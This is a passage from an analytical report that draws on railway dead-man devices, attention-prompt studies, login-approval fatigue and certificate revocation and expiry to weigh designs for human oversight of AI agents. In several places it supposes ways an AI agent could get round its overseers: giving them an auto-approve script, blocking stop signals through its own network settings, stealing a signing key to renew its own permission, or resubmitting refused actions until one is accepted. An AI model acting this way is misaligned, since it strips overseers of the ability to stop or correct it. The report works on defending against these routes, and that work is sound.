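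A remedy for one failure can make another more likely. A stiffer pedal is harder for a limp leg to hold down but more tiring for a healthy one, so more drivers may wedge it down with a stick. Frequent prompts catch a collapse sooner, but drivers are more likely to answer them out of habit. Automatic braking at signals avoids both problems, but it protects only against dangers it was designed to detect, such as passing a red signal or exceeding a speed limit.

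Managers' tolerance matters because it gives the other failures time to spread. Foisy described a railway culture in which workers gained standing by covering for colleagues and lost it by reporting them. Managers also had little day-to-day reason to intervene. A weighted pedal affects a trip only if the driver becomes incapacitated, which rarely happens, but replacing the pedals or taking trains out of service costs money immediately.

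Commanders of American nuclear missiles may also have defeated a safeguard, but the claim is disputed. In the 1960s, the United States added locks to its Minuteman missiles so that crews could not launch them without a code from higher authority. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders had set the code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977, because they worried more about a delay in wartime than about an unauthorized launch. If so, crews had standing permission that the lock was supposed to withhold. The US Air Force told Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile. Because the two accounts conflict, the story is much weaker evidence that organizations tolerate defeated safeguards than the railway inquiries, which include inspection counts and internal letters.

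### What the inquiries leave out

Official inquiries mostly follow disasters. When a driver faints and the train brakes itself to a halt, the result may be just a delay and an entry in a company's log. Suppose drivers lost consciousness 100 times, a dead-man device stopped 95 of the trains, and the other five crashed. Someone who read only the accident reports would see five failures and no successes. The inquiries can therefore show how a confirmation goes wrong but not how often, and a designer needs to know how often to choose between stop-on-signal and stop-unless-confirmed.

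It is hard to tell from the counts in these inquiries how often drivers defeated the devices. The Canadian inspections found one pedal in seven out of action, but would have missed engineers who removed their weights when they saw an inspector coming. Every sampled Tangara car had wear marks, but many drivers share each car and one persistent offender could have marked dozens of cars over the years, so the marks do not show that most drivers used flagsticks.

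Investigators also judge alternatives with hindsight. At Waterfall, they could calculate whether a particular vigilance device would have acted within 70 seconds because they knew where the train had crashed, but they could not observe how drivers would have treated that device after ten years of daily use. Some witnesses at the Hinton inquiry said engineers could bypass the newer alerter too, although Foisy found it much harder to tamper with than the pedal.

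The largest difference from AI oversight is that in most of these cases the operator interfered with the device, wanting to stretch a leg or avoid a nuisance, with no wish to crash. The record is therefore a useful guide to how people may behave when they have to approve an AI agent's actions or renew its permission to run. They too may get tired of a prompt that is almost always a formality, and their managers may prefer not to know how they deal with it.

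The accident record is less useful for predicting what an AI agent would do, because a train does nothing to get its pedal held down. An AI agent that can write software could offer its overseer a script that approves requests automatically, and the overseer might accept it for the same reason that engineers used brake shoes to hold down pedals. The agent would then have standing permission without forging a message or breaking any cryptography.

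## Experiments and surveys on people who must keep confirming

Researchers have studied how drivers respond to prompts on trips that end normally by recording their brain activity, asking about their habits and testing them in simulators. The results are relevant to *a*, the probability in the earlier model that an overseer confirms out of habit.

### Train drivers who answered while half asleep

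In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Marburg in West Germany doubted that the Sifa pedal could detect whether a train driver was alert. If the driver held it down for more than 30 seconds, a lamp lit, then a horn sounded, then the brakes came on. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, 1977) reported that drivers developed a rhythm that let them work such a device correctly even when their vigilance was low.

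The group also interviewed about 50 drivers (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983, *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*). The drivers said that deep sleep was rare but drowsiness fairly common. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes, dropped their heads and begun to snore, but still released the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. Working the pedal became instinctive after a couple of days and "second nature" after several months. The interviews were informal, and some drivers were reluctant to discuss a subject they regarded as taboo, but observations in the cab supported what the drivers said. Most drivers released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, long before the lamp would light, and kept up the rhythm while concentrating on something else.

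The drivers reported that most Sifa emergency stops happened during slow driving and switching maneuvers, which made it harder to attend to the pedal. A driver who missed a confirmation was therefore probably more often busy than asleep.

To see how a drowsy person could keep working a Sifa pedal, Peter and colleagues put volunteers in a dark, silent chamber for 160 minutes. The volunteers kept their eyes closed and had nothing to do except operate the Sifa, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). One person's EEG showed long periods of drowsiness and light sleep, but that person still released the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and never received a warning.

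The volunteers had learned to wake just long enough to confirm, rather than operating the pedal in their sleep. The EEG showed that their brain activity changed shortly before a release, as if they were waking up, and often reverted within seconds of it. Peter and colleagues concluded that correct operation of the Sifa did not guarantee an alert driver, and that the repeated waking was an extra strain.

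These published recordings are examples from a few people, none of whom was driving a train. However, the group had also fitted a simulated Sifa to a car and had people drive it at night on monotonous roads. Their driving deteriorated markedly, but even those with no training operated the device satisfactorily.

A later laboratory experiment compared 12 train drivers who knew the Sifa with 12 truck drivers who didn't. Nine train drivers and four truck drivers fell into light sleep at least once. Yet the truck drivers made all three errors that would have stopped a train, and the train drivers set off fewer horn warnings relative to how often they slept. Years of practice with the device seem to have made it worse at detecting sleep, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

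Drivers also fall asleep on real trains. In *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, Åkerstedt (2024) recalls a study with Lars Torsvall that recorded the EEGs of train drivers at work. During night driving, the brain waves associated with sleepiness increased considerably. Drivers fell asleep several times, and one passed a red signal without stopping. The study didn't measure responses to a vigilance device, so it supports only the part of the Marburg argument about sleepiness.

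Unanswered prompts may still be useful evidence that a driver is in trouble, although a driver who answers is not necessarily all right. In a recent simulator study of 14 professional train drivers, the number of missed reminders rose substantially with fatigue, but with so few drivers the increase was not statistically significant.

### Cancelling a warning without taking it in

On British railways, the Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal that is not clear. The driver must press a button to cancel the horn, or the brakes come on. Unlike the Sifa, this system requires a response only when there is something to notice.

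Drivers can still cancel a warning without noticing that they have done so. Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud (2021), in *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems*, describe a survey of 277 British drivers in which 56% said they had cancelled a warning automatically at least once in their careers, though only 2% said they did it daily. The survey may undercount this, because drivers may be unaware of doing it or unwilling to admit it. Data recorders on trains showed that some drivers began pressing the button before the horn had sounded.

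The survey counted drivers, so neither percentage is an estimate of a, which is a share of confirmations. A driver who cancels one warning a day without thinking may give proper attention to a hundred others.

One reason for the reflex is that the horn has too many meanings. The horn and the visual indicator beside it can together stand for four different signal displays and at least eight other conditions, including temporary speed limits. A driver passing a series of yellow signals hears the horn and presses the button each time, then has to do the same at a red one. In focus groups, 61% of drivers said they were occasionally unsure what had set off a warning, and 77% had at least occasionally forgotten what the signal showed after cancelling the horn.

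Ahmadi Rad and colleagues also describe Italian drivers who pressed a button to acknowledge a warning of a stop signal and then drove past the signal. The Italian system predicted what the next signal would show, but the signal had often cleared by the time the train arrived. Experienced drivers kept a hand ready and pressed the button without checking the display. The sound and the button were the same for "approach with caution" and "stop", so pressing the button did not show whether the driver had understood the warning.

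The warnings still helped drivers to look at signals, even though pressing the button didn't prove that they had looked. In an eye-tracking study, many of the drivers' first looks at a signal came after the warning sounded.

### Learning the timing, or removing the device

Car drivers adapt to prompts in much the same way. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise. It displays a reminder if it does not detect enough force on the steering wheel, and the warnings escalate if the driver ignores it. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, 14 people each drove a Tesla for about a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. On average they responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. The drivers learned the sequence well enough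 to do other things between reminders and respond before the warnings escalated.

The reminders got drivers to put their hands on the wheel. But the car measured force on the wheel, which a driver can apply without looking at the road. Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is among Tesla owners, who may have used the system for years.

Other people bypass the need to confirm altogether. Many factory machines have an interlocked guard, which lets the machine run only while a door or cover is closed. In 2006, Germany's statutory accident insurers published a survey estimating that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines had been bypassed, permanently or some of the time. The reasons included working faster and more precisely, seeing the workpiece better and avoiding interruptions.

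Most of these reasons come from wanting to do the job well. Someone setting up a lathe may need to see the cutting edge while the machine turns. If the guard allows only full production with the door closed, they can't do this without bypassing it. Adding a safe slow-speed mode for setup would remove this reason to bypass the guard, but making the lock harder to defeat would not. The figure covers guards in one industry and can't be used to estimate how many people would bypass an approval prompt, but the reasons are likely to carry over. An overseer who must approve forty harmless steps to finish one task also wants to work faster and avoid interruptions.

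### Monitoring the person instead of asking

A camera that watches people's eyes might be a better source of confirmation than a button if they can press the button while asleep or distracted. Mok (2024) argues for this kind of monitoring on British trains in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*. The existing vigilance device waits for 60 seconds of inactivity and then gives the driver 5 seconds to respond. At 125 miles an hour, a train covers about two and a quarter miles in those 65 seconds. Mok estimates that monitoring the driver directly could detect sleep in two seconds.

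Mok also cites an industry finding that lapses of alertness or attention contributed to 49% of the incidents in which British trains passed a stop signal, and that the driver was asleep or incapacitated in another 4%. A device that checks only whether the driver is conscious would miss most of these cases. A camera might also catch a driver looking away from the track.

Mok's two-second figure is a design estimate, and a simulator trial for the US Federal Railroad Administration shows how hard it would be to achieve. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, recruited nine passenger train engineers for a simulated night run between Delaware and New Jersey. Each direction took about two hours at 80 miles an hour, with no station stops and very little for the engineers to do. A single camera above the controls tracked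 each engineer's head, eyelids and gaze, and five of the engineers also wore eye-tracking glasses.

The camera usually tracked the head well, but it lost track of the face when engineers stood up, leaned back or moved around the cab. They moved more as they grew tired, because it helped them stay awake, so the camera tended to lose data when it was most needed. The longest period of poor head tracking lasted 267 seconds. Dunn and colleagues point out that the system could not distinguish a tracking failure from an engineer who had left the cab or collapsed out of view.

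Suppose a railway let a train keep running only while the camera could see an alert face. If the train stopped whenever the camera lost the face, an engineer who stood up to stay awake would cause a false stop. If the railway allowed a grace period as long as the longest gap in the trial, a train at 80 miles an hour could travel almost six miles with an unconscious engineer. Several cameras would reduce the gaps but cost more.

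The glasses moved with the engineer but had to fit tightly, and the engineers found them uncomfortable. When the glasses slipped, the system lost track of the eyes. In one session it could not find either pupil for almost five minutes, and in another it recorded a three-minute eye closure that video showed had not happened.

Measurements of attention were less reliable than measurements of closed eyes. The camera tracked pupils poorly for more than half of every session. It recorded 64 periods of more than ten seconds in which an engineer appeared not to be watching the track, and only five in which the eyes stayed closed for that long. But 58 of the 64 came from the five engineers who also wore the glasses, and the glasses' infrared lights may have interfered with the camera. Some of the inattention was probably real, since several engineers said afterwards they had struggled to stay focused.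 Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for use in real cabs.

Similar problems have arisen on the road. According to the National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016), early eye-closure cameras could not distinguish a truck driver closing his eyes from one turning to check a side mirror. Even an accurate alarm may encourage drowsy people to carry on. A study of Connecticut roads with rumble strips, grooves that make a car vibrate as it drifts off the road, found some evidence that tired drivers were relying on the strips to wake them. Crashes increased on some stretches without strips, relative to stretches of the same roads with them.

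### Approving an action or vetoing it

The experiments so far concern people who must show they are alert. An overseer of an AI agent will often also have to judge particular actions. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten ways to divide decisions between a person and a computer. In one, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. In the next, the computer announces its choice and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

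Researchers on aircraft automation use the term "management by consent" for stop-unless-confirmed applied to a single action, and "management by exception" for stop-on-signal with a deadline. If a computer proposes a new route and the pilot doesn't respond because he is dealing with a sick passenger, the aircraft stays on its old route under management by consent and turns under management by exception.

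Consent appears to give the pilot more control, and most of the airline pilots Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed preferred it. In 2001, Olson and Sarter published an experiment on how well it works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. They received instructions from air traffic control and had to approve how the automation proposed to respond. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the automation was going to carry out a reasonable instruction in the wrong way.

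The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction wrongly, and most often missed cases in which it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the displays and to gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation. An overseer faces the same kind of problem when an agent fixes the bug it was asked to fix but also changes a security setting.

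This experiment shows that trained professionals approve things they would have rejected if they had understood them. It comes closest to the choice between the two designs, but it tested only consent, so it does not show whether the pilots would have done better with a veto. There is little reason to expect that they would, because a pilot who sees no conflict has no reason to veto either.

A laboratory experiment by Grier et al. (2003) compared the two kinds of response. In one task, which resembles sending a stop signal, people watched a series of events and pressed a button when they saw a rare critical one. In the other, which resembles confirming that all is well, they pressed the button for every ordinary event and held back when they saw a critical one. Performance declined over time in both tasks, and the tasks were equally demanding and stressful.

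Grier et al. had designed the second task to make responding routine, so they expected to see mindlessness there if it caused the decline. They concluded instead that people tire because sustained attention takes effort. If so, reminding overseers to concentrate or switching from one design to the other will not help much, and shorter shifts are more promising.

### How watching for a rare danger wears people down

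Stop-on-signal also depends on attention, and the evidence against relying on attention is older. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional unusual movements. According to the National Academies, their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on partly automated cars, puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes. It also reports that one such car needed its driver to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, which leaves hours of watching between interventions.

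*From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) identified 18 features of the classic laboratory vigilance tasks, such as rare signals and long, isolated sessions. The driving tasks that researchers had used to study vigilance shared only 36% of these features on average, and the published descriptions often didn't say whether a feature was present. The size of the decline in vigilance in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size on the road, or in an office where someone oversees software.

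Suppose that, in the probability model, fatigue raises both a and m, the chance of failing to send a stop signal, by ten percentage points. With the original invented numbers, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.60 to 0.65 under stop-on-signal and from 0.145 to 0.24 under stop-unless-confirmed. The increase is smaller under stop-on-signal because the agent in the example would have blocked half of the signals lost to fatigue anyway. Stop-unless-confirmed remains much better in this example, but its advantage shrinks as the overseer tires.

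There is also no good reason to assume that *m* and *a* rise together. Prompts can interrupt a lapse of attention, as the British horn seems to do, which would keep *a* down. But prompts that always have the same answer can train people to respond without looking, which would raise *a*. Which effect is stronger depends on how the designer writes and times the prompts.

### What makes a confirmation informative

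A confirmation is informative if an attentive person is much more likely to give it than an inattentive one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overseer is inattentive 5% of the time. An attentive overseer always answers a simple prompt, and an inattentive one answers it 95% of the time. After an answer, the chance that the overseer is inattentive is

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 4.8%.

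The answer gives the system almost no information, since the chance of inattention was 5% before it. If inattentive overseers answered a harder prompt correctly only 10% of the time and attentive ones 98% of the time, a correct answer would lower the chance of inattention to about 0.5%. But attentive overseers would then fail 2% of their prompts, so if every failure halted the system, about 30% of the halts would be false, compared with none under the simple prompt.

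Irregular timing, as in East Germany's Sifa 86, makes it harder to respond without paying attention, but it would not necessarily expose someone who is asleep. In one of the Marburg recordings, the horn woke a person from light sleep, and they still worked the pedal in time. Catching such cases requires a shorter response time, which also catches people who are busy. Unpredictable prompts are more likely than self-paced ones to arrive during a difficult task, and most of the Sifa's emergency stops already happened at such moments.

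A response that depends on the situation is stronger evidence, because the person has to know something about the situation to give it. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues recommend different sounds for different warnings and different buttons to acknowledge them. A driver who must press one button for caution and another for stop cannot rely on a single reflex. Similarly, an overseer of an AI agent might have to identify the database the agent is about to change before approving the change. Responses like these take longer and lead to honest mistakes.

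Such questions are also limited because the system must already have the correct answer to mark a response right or wrong. If a train's equipment detects that the next signal is red, it can apply the brakes itself, and Ahmadi Rad and colleagues conclude that automatic braking should respond to the unsafe situation, not to a driver's failure to acknowledge it. Questions are most useful for keeping a person informed enough to judge things the system cannot. A designer could test that judgment by occasionally planting a harmless request that the overseer ought to refuse. The share of planted requests that people approve would also give an estimate of a, provided the overseers cannot recognize them.

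Prompts also need to be worth answering. The National Academies warn that even a moderate rate of false alarms can annoy drivers, reduce their trust and make them less likely to comply with later warnings, as the Italian drivers illustrate. Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more real dangers. Prompts also become rarer, so the overseer goes back to watching for an event that almost never happens.

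False halts matter for the same reason, and recovering from a justified halt can be awkward too. *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains* describes a Chinese device that sounds an alarm if the driver has not pressed a pedal for 30 seconds and stops the train 7 seconds later. With only one driver aboard, a driver who was too drowsy to press the pedal must also restart the train.

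Low effort is the condition that conflicts most with the others. The German drivers usually worked the pedal with their feet, and older ones blamed it for backaches and leg pain. Such discomfort gives people a reason to wedge a pedal, as some Canadian and Australian drivers did. But an easier response is also easier to give while half asleep. The effort should therefore go into understanding what needs a decision, and the response itself should be quick. For example, an overseer might spend a minute reading a clear account of a proposed payment, then approve or refuse it with a single click. If there are many payments and nearly all are correct, even that minute will seem wasteful, and the overseer will be tempted to click without reading.

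## Computer networks in which an attacker blocks or forges the message

Engineers who secure websites have to assume that someone is trying to defeat their signals, which railway engineers mostly did not have to do. Over more than a decade, website engineers have come to rely less on stop signals and more on permissions that expire.

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a file that links the bank's web address to a public key. An organization called a certificate authority has signed the file, and the browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. The server then proves that it has the matching private key. Until the certificate expires, a thief who copies that private key can impersonate the bank to anyone whose connection the thief can intercept.

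The bank can ask the authority to revoke the certificate early. Revocation is a stop signal, because browsers keep accepting the certificate until they receive notice of the revocation. A browser can check whether the certificate is still good through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). It queries one of the authority's servers, called a responder, which returns a signed answer.

### Checks that an attacker can block

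Browser makers also had to decide what the browser should do when the responder doesn't answer. Engineers call rejecting the certificate hard-fail and accepting it soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives three reasons why browsers chose soft-fail. Some queries get lost on a noisy network. Hotel Wi-Fi often shows guests a login page that needs a certificate but blocks access to the responder. And under hard-fail, anyone who knocked a responder offline would also take down the websites that depended on it.

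But a thief with a stolen key can use it only by intercepting the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually block the query too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, made this argument in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), comparing soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". In the table of blocked and forged messages, this is a blocked stop signal, which results in a missed stop.

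Kirk Hall, who had worked for a certificate authority, disagreed and in 2017 asked browser makers to turn the checks back on. Hall argued that even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, the other 90% would protect people. Markham (2017), of Firefox's maker Mozilla, replied in *Certificate lifetimes* by quoting Langley's comparison. Hall's 90% applies to ordinary days. In the earlier probability model, b might be 0.1 across all connections but still close to 1 during an attack, the only time a revoked certificate does harm.

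An attacker who can't block the query may be able to replay an old answer. A responder's answers typically stay valid for several days, so the attacker can save a "good" answer issued before the certificate was revoked and present it afterwards.

Soft-fail still helps against an attacker who has no control over the channel. Langley's example is someone who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key. That attacker usually can't intercept the recipient's internet connection, so even a soft-fail check is a real obstacle. An AI agent that controls its own server's network settings could block a stop signal much more easily than the emailer could block that check.

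Chrome's developers changed the stop signal by regularly sending every copy of Chrome a list of important revoked certificates, instead of waiting for each browser to ask. Defeating the list is much harder than defeating a query, because the attacker has to block every update from revocation onwards, not only during the attack. However, the list was never complete, and an attacker who controlled a victim's whole connection for weeks could still block it.

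### Requiring a fresh answer

The strict alternative, OCSP Must-Staple, turned the stop signal into a confirmation. The website's server fetched the signed answer from the responder and attached ("stapled") it to the certificate. The certificate carried an instruction for browsers to reject it if no valid answer was attached. A thief no longer gained anything by blocking the query, and could replay an old answer only until it expired.

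In 2018, Chung, Lok and colleagues, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, measured whether the web could support this. They queried 536 responders every hour for more than four months from six places around the world, and there was never an hour when all of them answered. The average failure rate ranged from 2.2% of queries in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. More than a third of the responders had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. During one two-hour outage at the authority Comodo, about 163,000 of the world's million most popular sites could not have obtained a fresh answer from Oregon, Sydney or Seoul.

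If those sites had used Must-Staple and had no earlier answer to fall back on, browsers that enforced it would have refused to connect. This would have been a false stop caused by a blocked confirmation, though the block came from a fault rather than an attack. In principle the sites could have kept working through the outage, because the median answer was valid for a week. A server that fetches a new answer halfway through the week has three and a half days before the old one expires. Chung and colleagues therefore did not regard the responders as the main barrier.

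The server software wasted much of that margin. When Apache, a widely used web server, could not reach the responder, it discarded its stored answer even if that answer was still valid. At other times it kept sending expired answers. Nginx, another popular server, sent its first visitor no answer. Either program could therefore make a healthy site unreachable for some visitors.

Eighty-five responders issued answers that became valid at the moment they were sent, so a computer with a slightly slow clock would reject them as not yet valid. Eleven responders gave answers that were valid for more than a month, and one answer was valid for 1,251 days. An attacker who saved that answer could have used it for years after a revocation.

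Few site owners adopted Must-Staple. Chung and colleagues found it in 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates. Of the major browsers they tested, only Firefox enforced it, and its iPhone version did not. The others connected even without the required confirmation that the certificate had not been revoked, so a site owner who accepted the extra risk of downtime got no protection for most visitors.

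Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that had issued 97% of those certificates, later dropped the idea. Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, blamed the lack of browser support and the risk of downtime from popular web servers. On August 6, 2025, Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP responders. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, since each query from a browser told the authority which site someone was visiting. The service had also been expensive to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now provides revocation information only through lists of revoked certificates. Google's certificate authority also planned to drop OCSP, but postponed the change to May 1, 2026, because some customers needed more time (Google, *October 2025*, 2025).

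### Letting certificates run out

A certificate that lasts only a few days needs no separate confirmation, because the authority confirms it by issuing the next one. Langley suggested this in 2014 as a more scalable answer to the revocation problem. In January 2026 Let's Encrypt began offering everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. If no revocation gets through, a thief who steals the private key can use it for at most that long, compared with up to 90 days for the standard certificate.

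Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates remain optional. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, said Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default because some sites have not automated renewals or are uncomfortable with such a short lifetime.

The rest of the industry is moving the same way more slowly. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates in steps:

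| From | Maximum lifetime | Minimum renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | About 1 |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | About 2 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | About 4 |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | About 8 |

Twenty-five authorities voted for the change, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets an even lower maximum of 45 days by February 2028.

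CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) also covers ways revocation can fail when nobody blocks the message. For revocation to work, someone has to notice the problem, the certificate authority has to revoke the certificate, the news has to reach the browser, and the browser has to respond to it. Authorities do not always revoke certificates by the deadline the rules set. An expiry date needs none of these steps once the certificate exists. It also ends permissions that nobody knew were out of date, such as a certificate still held by the former owner of a web address.

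Short-lived certificates must be renewed more often, and a site whose renewal fails goes down even though nobody has attacked it. Zorz (2026), in *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*, reports a survey of 500 senior IT and security staff in which 61% said their organization had suffered a certificate-related outage or incident in the past year. Only 4% had automated more than 90% of their renewals. Sectigo, which commissioned the survey, sells certificates and benefits from alarm about them. The 61% figure doesn't show how often any one certificate fails, because it counts organizations, many of which have thousands of certificates, and includes incidents other than missed renewals.

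Renewing a certificate early leaves time to repair a failed renewal. A site that renews a 90-day certificate when a third of its lifetime remains has 30 days to do so. With a 160-hour certificate, the same policy leaves about 53 hours, which could pass over a holiday weekend before anyone checked.

People can also override the halt. Many browsers let visitors dismiss the warning that a site's certificate has expired. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of certificate warnings and Firefox users about a third. Most of these warnings come from harmless mistakes, so people had learned to ignore them, much as some train drivers learned to cancel a horn without checking the signal. The difference between the two browsers suggests that the warning's design also matters.

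### Issuing keys that anyone could work out

Expiry protects against a stolen certificate but not against someone who can sign new ones. On October 17, 2026, *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) reported that eight issuing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, could be guessed. Each private key should have been a random 384-bit number, but all eight were below 256, including 4 and 56. Anyone could recover the keys by trying numbers in order, which took Helme less than a second for all eight.

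With such a key, an attacker could have signed a certificate for any website. Shorter certificate lifetimes would not have helped, because the attacker could have signed a new certificate whenever the old one expired. In the table, this is a forged confirmation, which produces a missed stop. The only remedy was to send a stop signal, by telling every browser and program to stop trusting eMudhra's keys.

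That signal reached some software much faster than others. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* records that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had finished blocking the keys in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to restart their browsers. Chrome blocked them the same day. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Apple's devices blocked them on October 19 and Microsoft's on October 20.

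Much other software never checks for revocation by default. Helme lists common programming languages and download tools among the software that kept trusting the keys until someone updated it. Chrome users were probably safe even before the block, because Chrome requires each certificate to appear in a public log, and no website certificate signed with these keys ever did. eMudhra has since announced that it will leave the global website-certificate business (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*).

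As with Deochake's heartbeats, an AI agent that obtained the signing key could keep renewing its own permission. A public log like Chrome's would help, since the overseer could compare the logged permissions with those they remembered giving.

### Leases and the choice of term

Computer scientists had worked out the basic theory of expiring permission by 1989. In *Leases*, published that year, Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University considered computers that share files through a central server. Each computer keeps copies of the files it uses often. Before anyone changes a file, the server must ensure that no other computer will go on using an old copy.

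Before making a change, the server could send each computer a message telling it to discard its copy. But if a computer has crashed or lost its connection, the server can't tell whether the message arrived and may have to delay the change indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton solved this by attaching a lease to each copy, which lets a computer use the copy for a fixed term. If the server can't reach the computer, it waits for the lease to expire, which requires no communication, and then makes the change.

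When the channel works, the server asks the holder to give up the copy immediately, and waits for the lease to expire only if no reply comes. A lease can therefore combine a fast stop signal with a slower but more dependable default.

The server's designer has to choose the term. A short one reduces the wait after a failure but requires more renewals. If a computer reads a file R times a second and the term is t seconds, one renewal covers the read that prompted it and about R × t later reads. The share of reads that need a message to the server is therefore about

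1 / (1 + R × t).

At 0.9 reads a second, close to the rate Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second term cuts the share from 100% to 10%. A 30-second term cuts it to about 3.6% but triples the longest wait. A fairly short term can therefore be a good choice, because it provides most of the savings.

Leases also depend on clocks. If the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the holder may keep using a copy after the lease has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary messages. A well-designed holder therefore stops a little early, to allow for clock error and the time messages take to arrive.

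Gray and Cheriton designed leases for honest machines that might break down. The holder has to stop using its copy when the term ends, and a dishonest holder could keep using it. Certificates avoid this weakness because the visitor's browser, not the website, checks the expiry date. Deochake's heartbeats avoid it in the same way, because the services that the agent tries to use do the checking.

### WannaCry, Polish trains and login requests

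In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread between Windows computers around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it shut itself down. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it. After that, new copies that reached the address shut down.

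WannaCry kept running on some networks because it never got an answer from the address it checked. Some organizations blocked the address because they thought it was part of the attack. Others let their computers reach the web only through an intermediary server, which WannaCry couldn't use. Defenders who were trying to help were therefore partly responsible for the blocked stop signal and the missed stop. If WannaCry had instead needed an answer to keep running, the same blocks would have halted it.

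The Polish railways had the opposite problem. Their trains carry radios that apply the emergency brakes when they receive a particular sequence of three tones. On the night of August 25, 2023, someone broadcast those tones near the city of Szczecin and stopped about 20 trains. The tones were public knowledge and the receivers could not check who had sent them, so the attack needed only cheap radio equipment. This attack matches the cell for a forged stop signal, which causes a false stop. The trains stopped safely, and the main harm was delay.

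Requiring a signature on the stop signal would have prevented the forgeries. But a railway worker who sees a broken rail may not have a device with the right key, and a faulty signature would block a necessary stop. Letting anyone send a stop signal is reasonable when a false stop does little harm. If an AI agent can safely pause at any moment, accepting some forged stops may be better than ignoring a real one.

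In attacks on login approvals, the forged message is a confirmation. Many employers require staff to enter a password and then approve the login on their phones. The login fails unless they approve it, so this is a stop-unless-confirmed design for a single action. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger the approval request again and again, often at night, until the owner gives in and approves one.

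In September 2022, Uber described an attack on its own network. The attacker had probably bought a contractor's password and then repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login, which kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one. The approval came from the contractor's own phone, so no signature check would have caught it. This false confirmation caused a missed stop, because the login went ahead when it should have been blocked.

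Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every request had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the chance that a user would accept at least one would be 18% after 20 requests and 63% after 100. Real people vary more than this assumes, since some would never accept and others might become more suspicious or more tired with each request.

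Microsoft responded by making users type a number shown on the login screen. Someone who isn't trying to log in can't see the number, so they can no longer approve a request with a tap just because they are tired of the prompts, although an attacker might still phone them and read the number out. Another remedy is to limit the number of requests. An AI agent that can resubmit a refused action without limit has the same advantage as the attacker at Uber. The software around the agent could treat a refusal as final until a person reopens the question, and could also detect reworded versions of the refused request.

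### Automatic renewal and human judgment

This evidence supports expiry over revocation where someone who wants a system to keep running can block messages. The strongest support comes from the browser makers and certificate authorities, who tried both at very large scale and voted for shorter certificate lifetimes despite the extra work for themselves and their customers. They also kept stop signals, and the eMudhra case shows why they still need them.

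Website certificates are a less complete model for AI oversight, because shorter lifetimes are practical only when programs handle the renewals. To renew a certificate, a program shows the authority that it still controls the web address, but nobody checks whether the site has started cheating its customers. Langley pointed out that an attacker who takes over a site can pass the same test and obtain new certificates. Similarly, an agent that had begun to do harm would keep receiving automatic permissions as long as its server and keys were in order.

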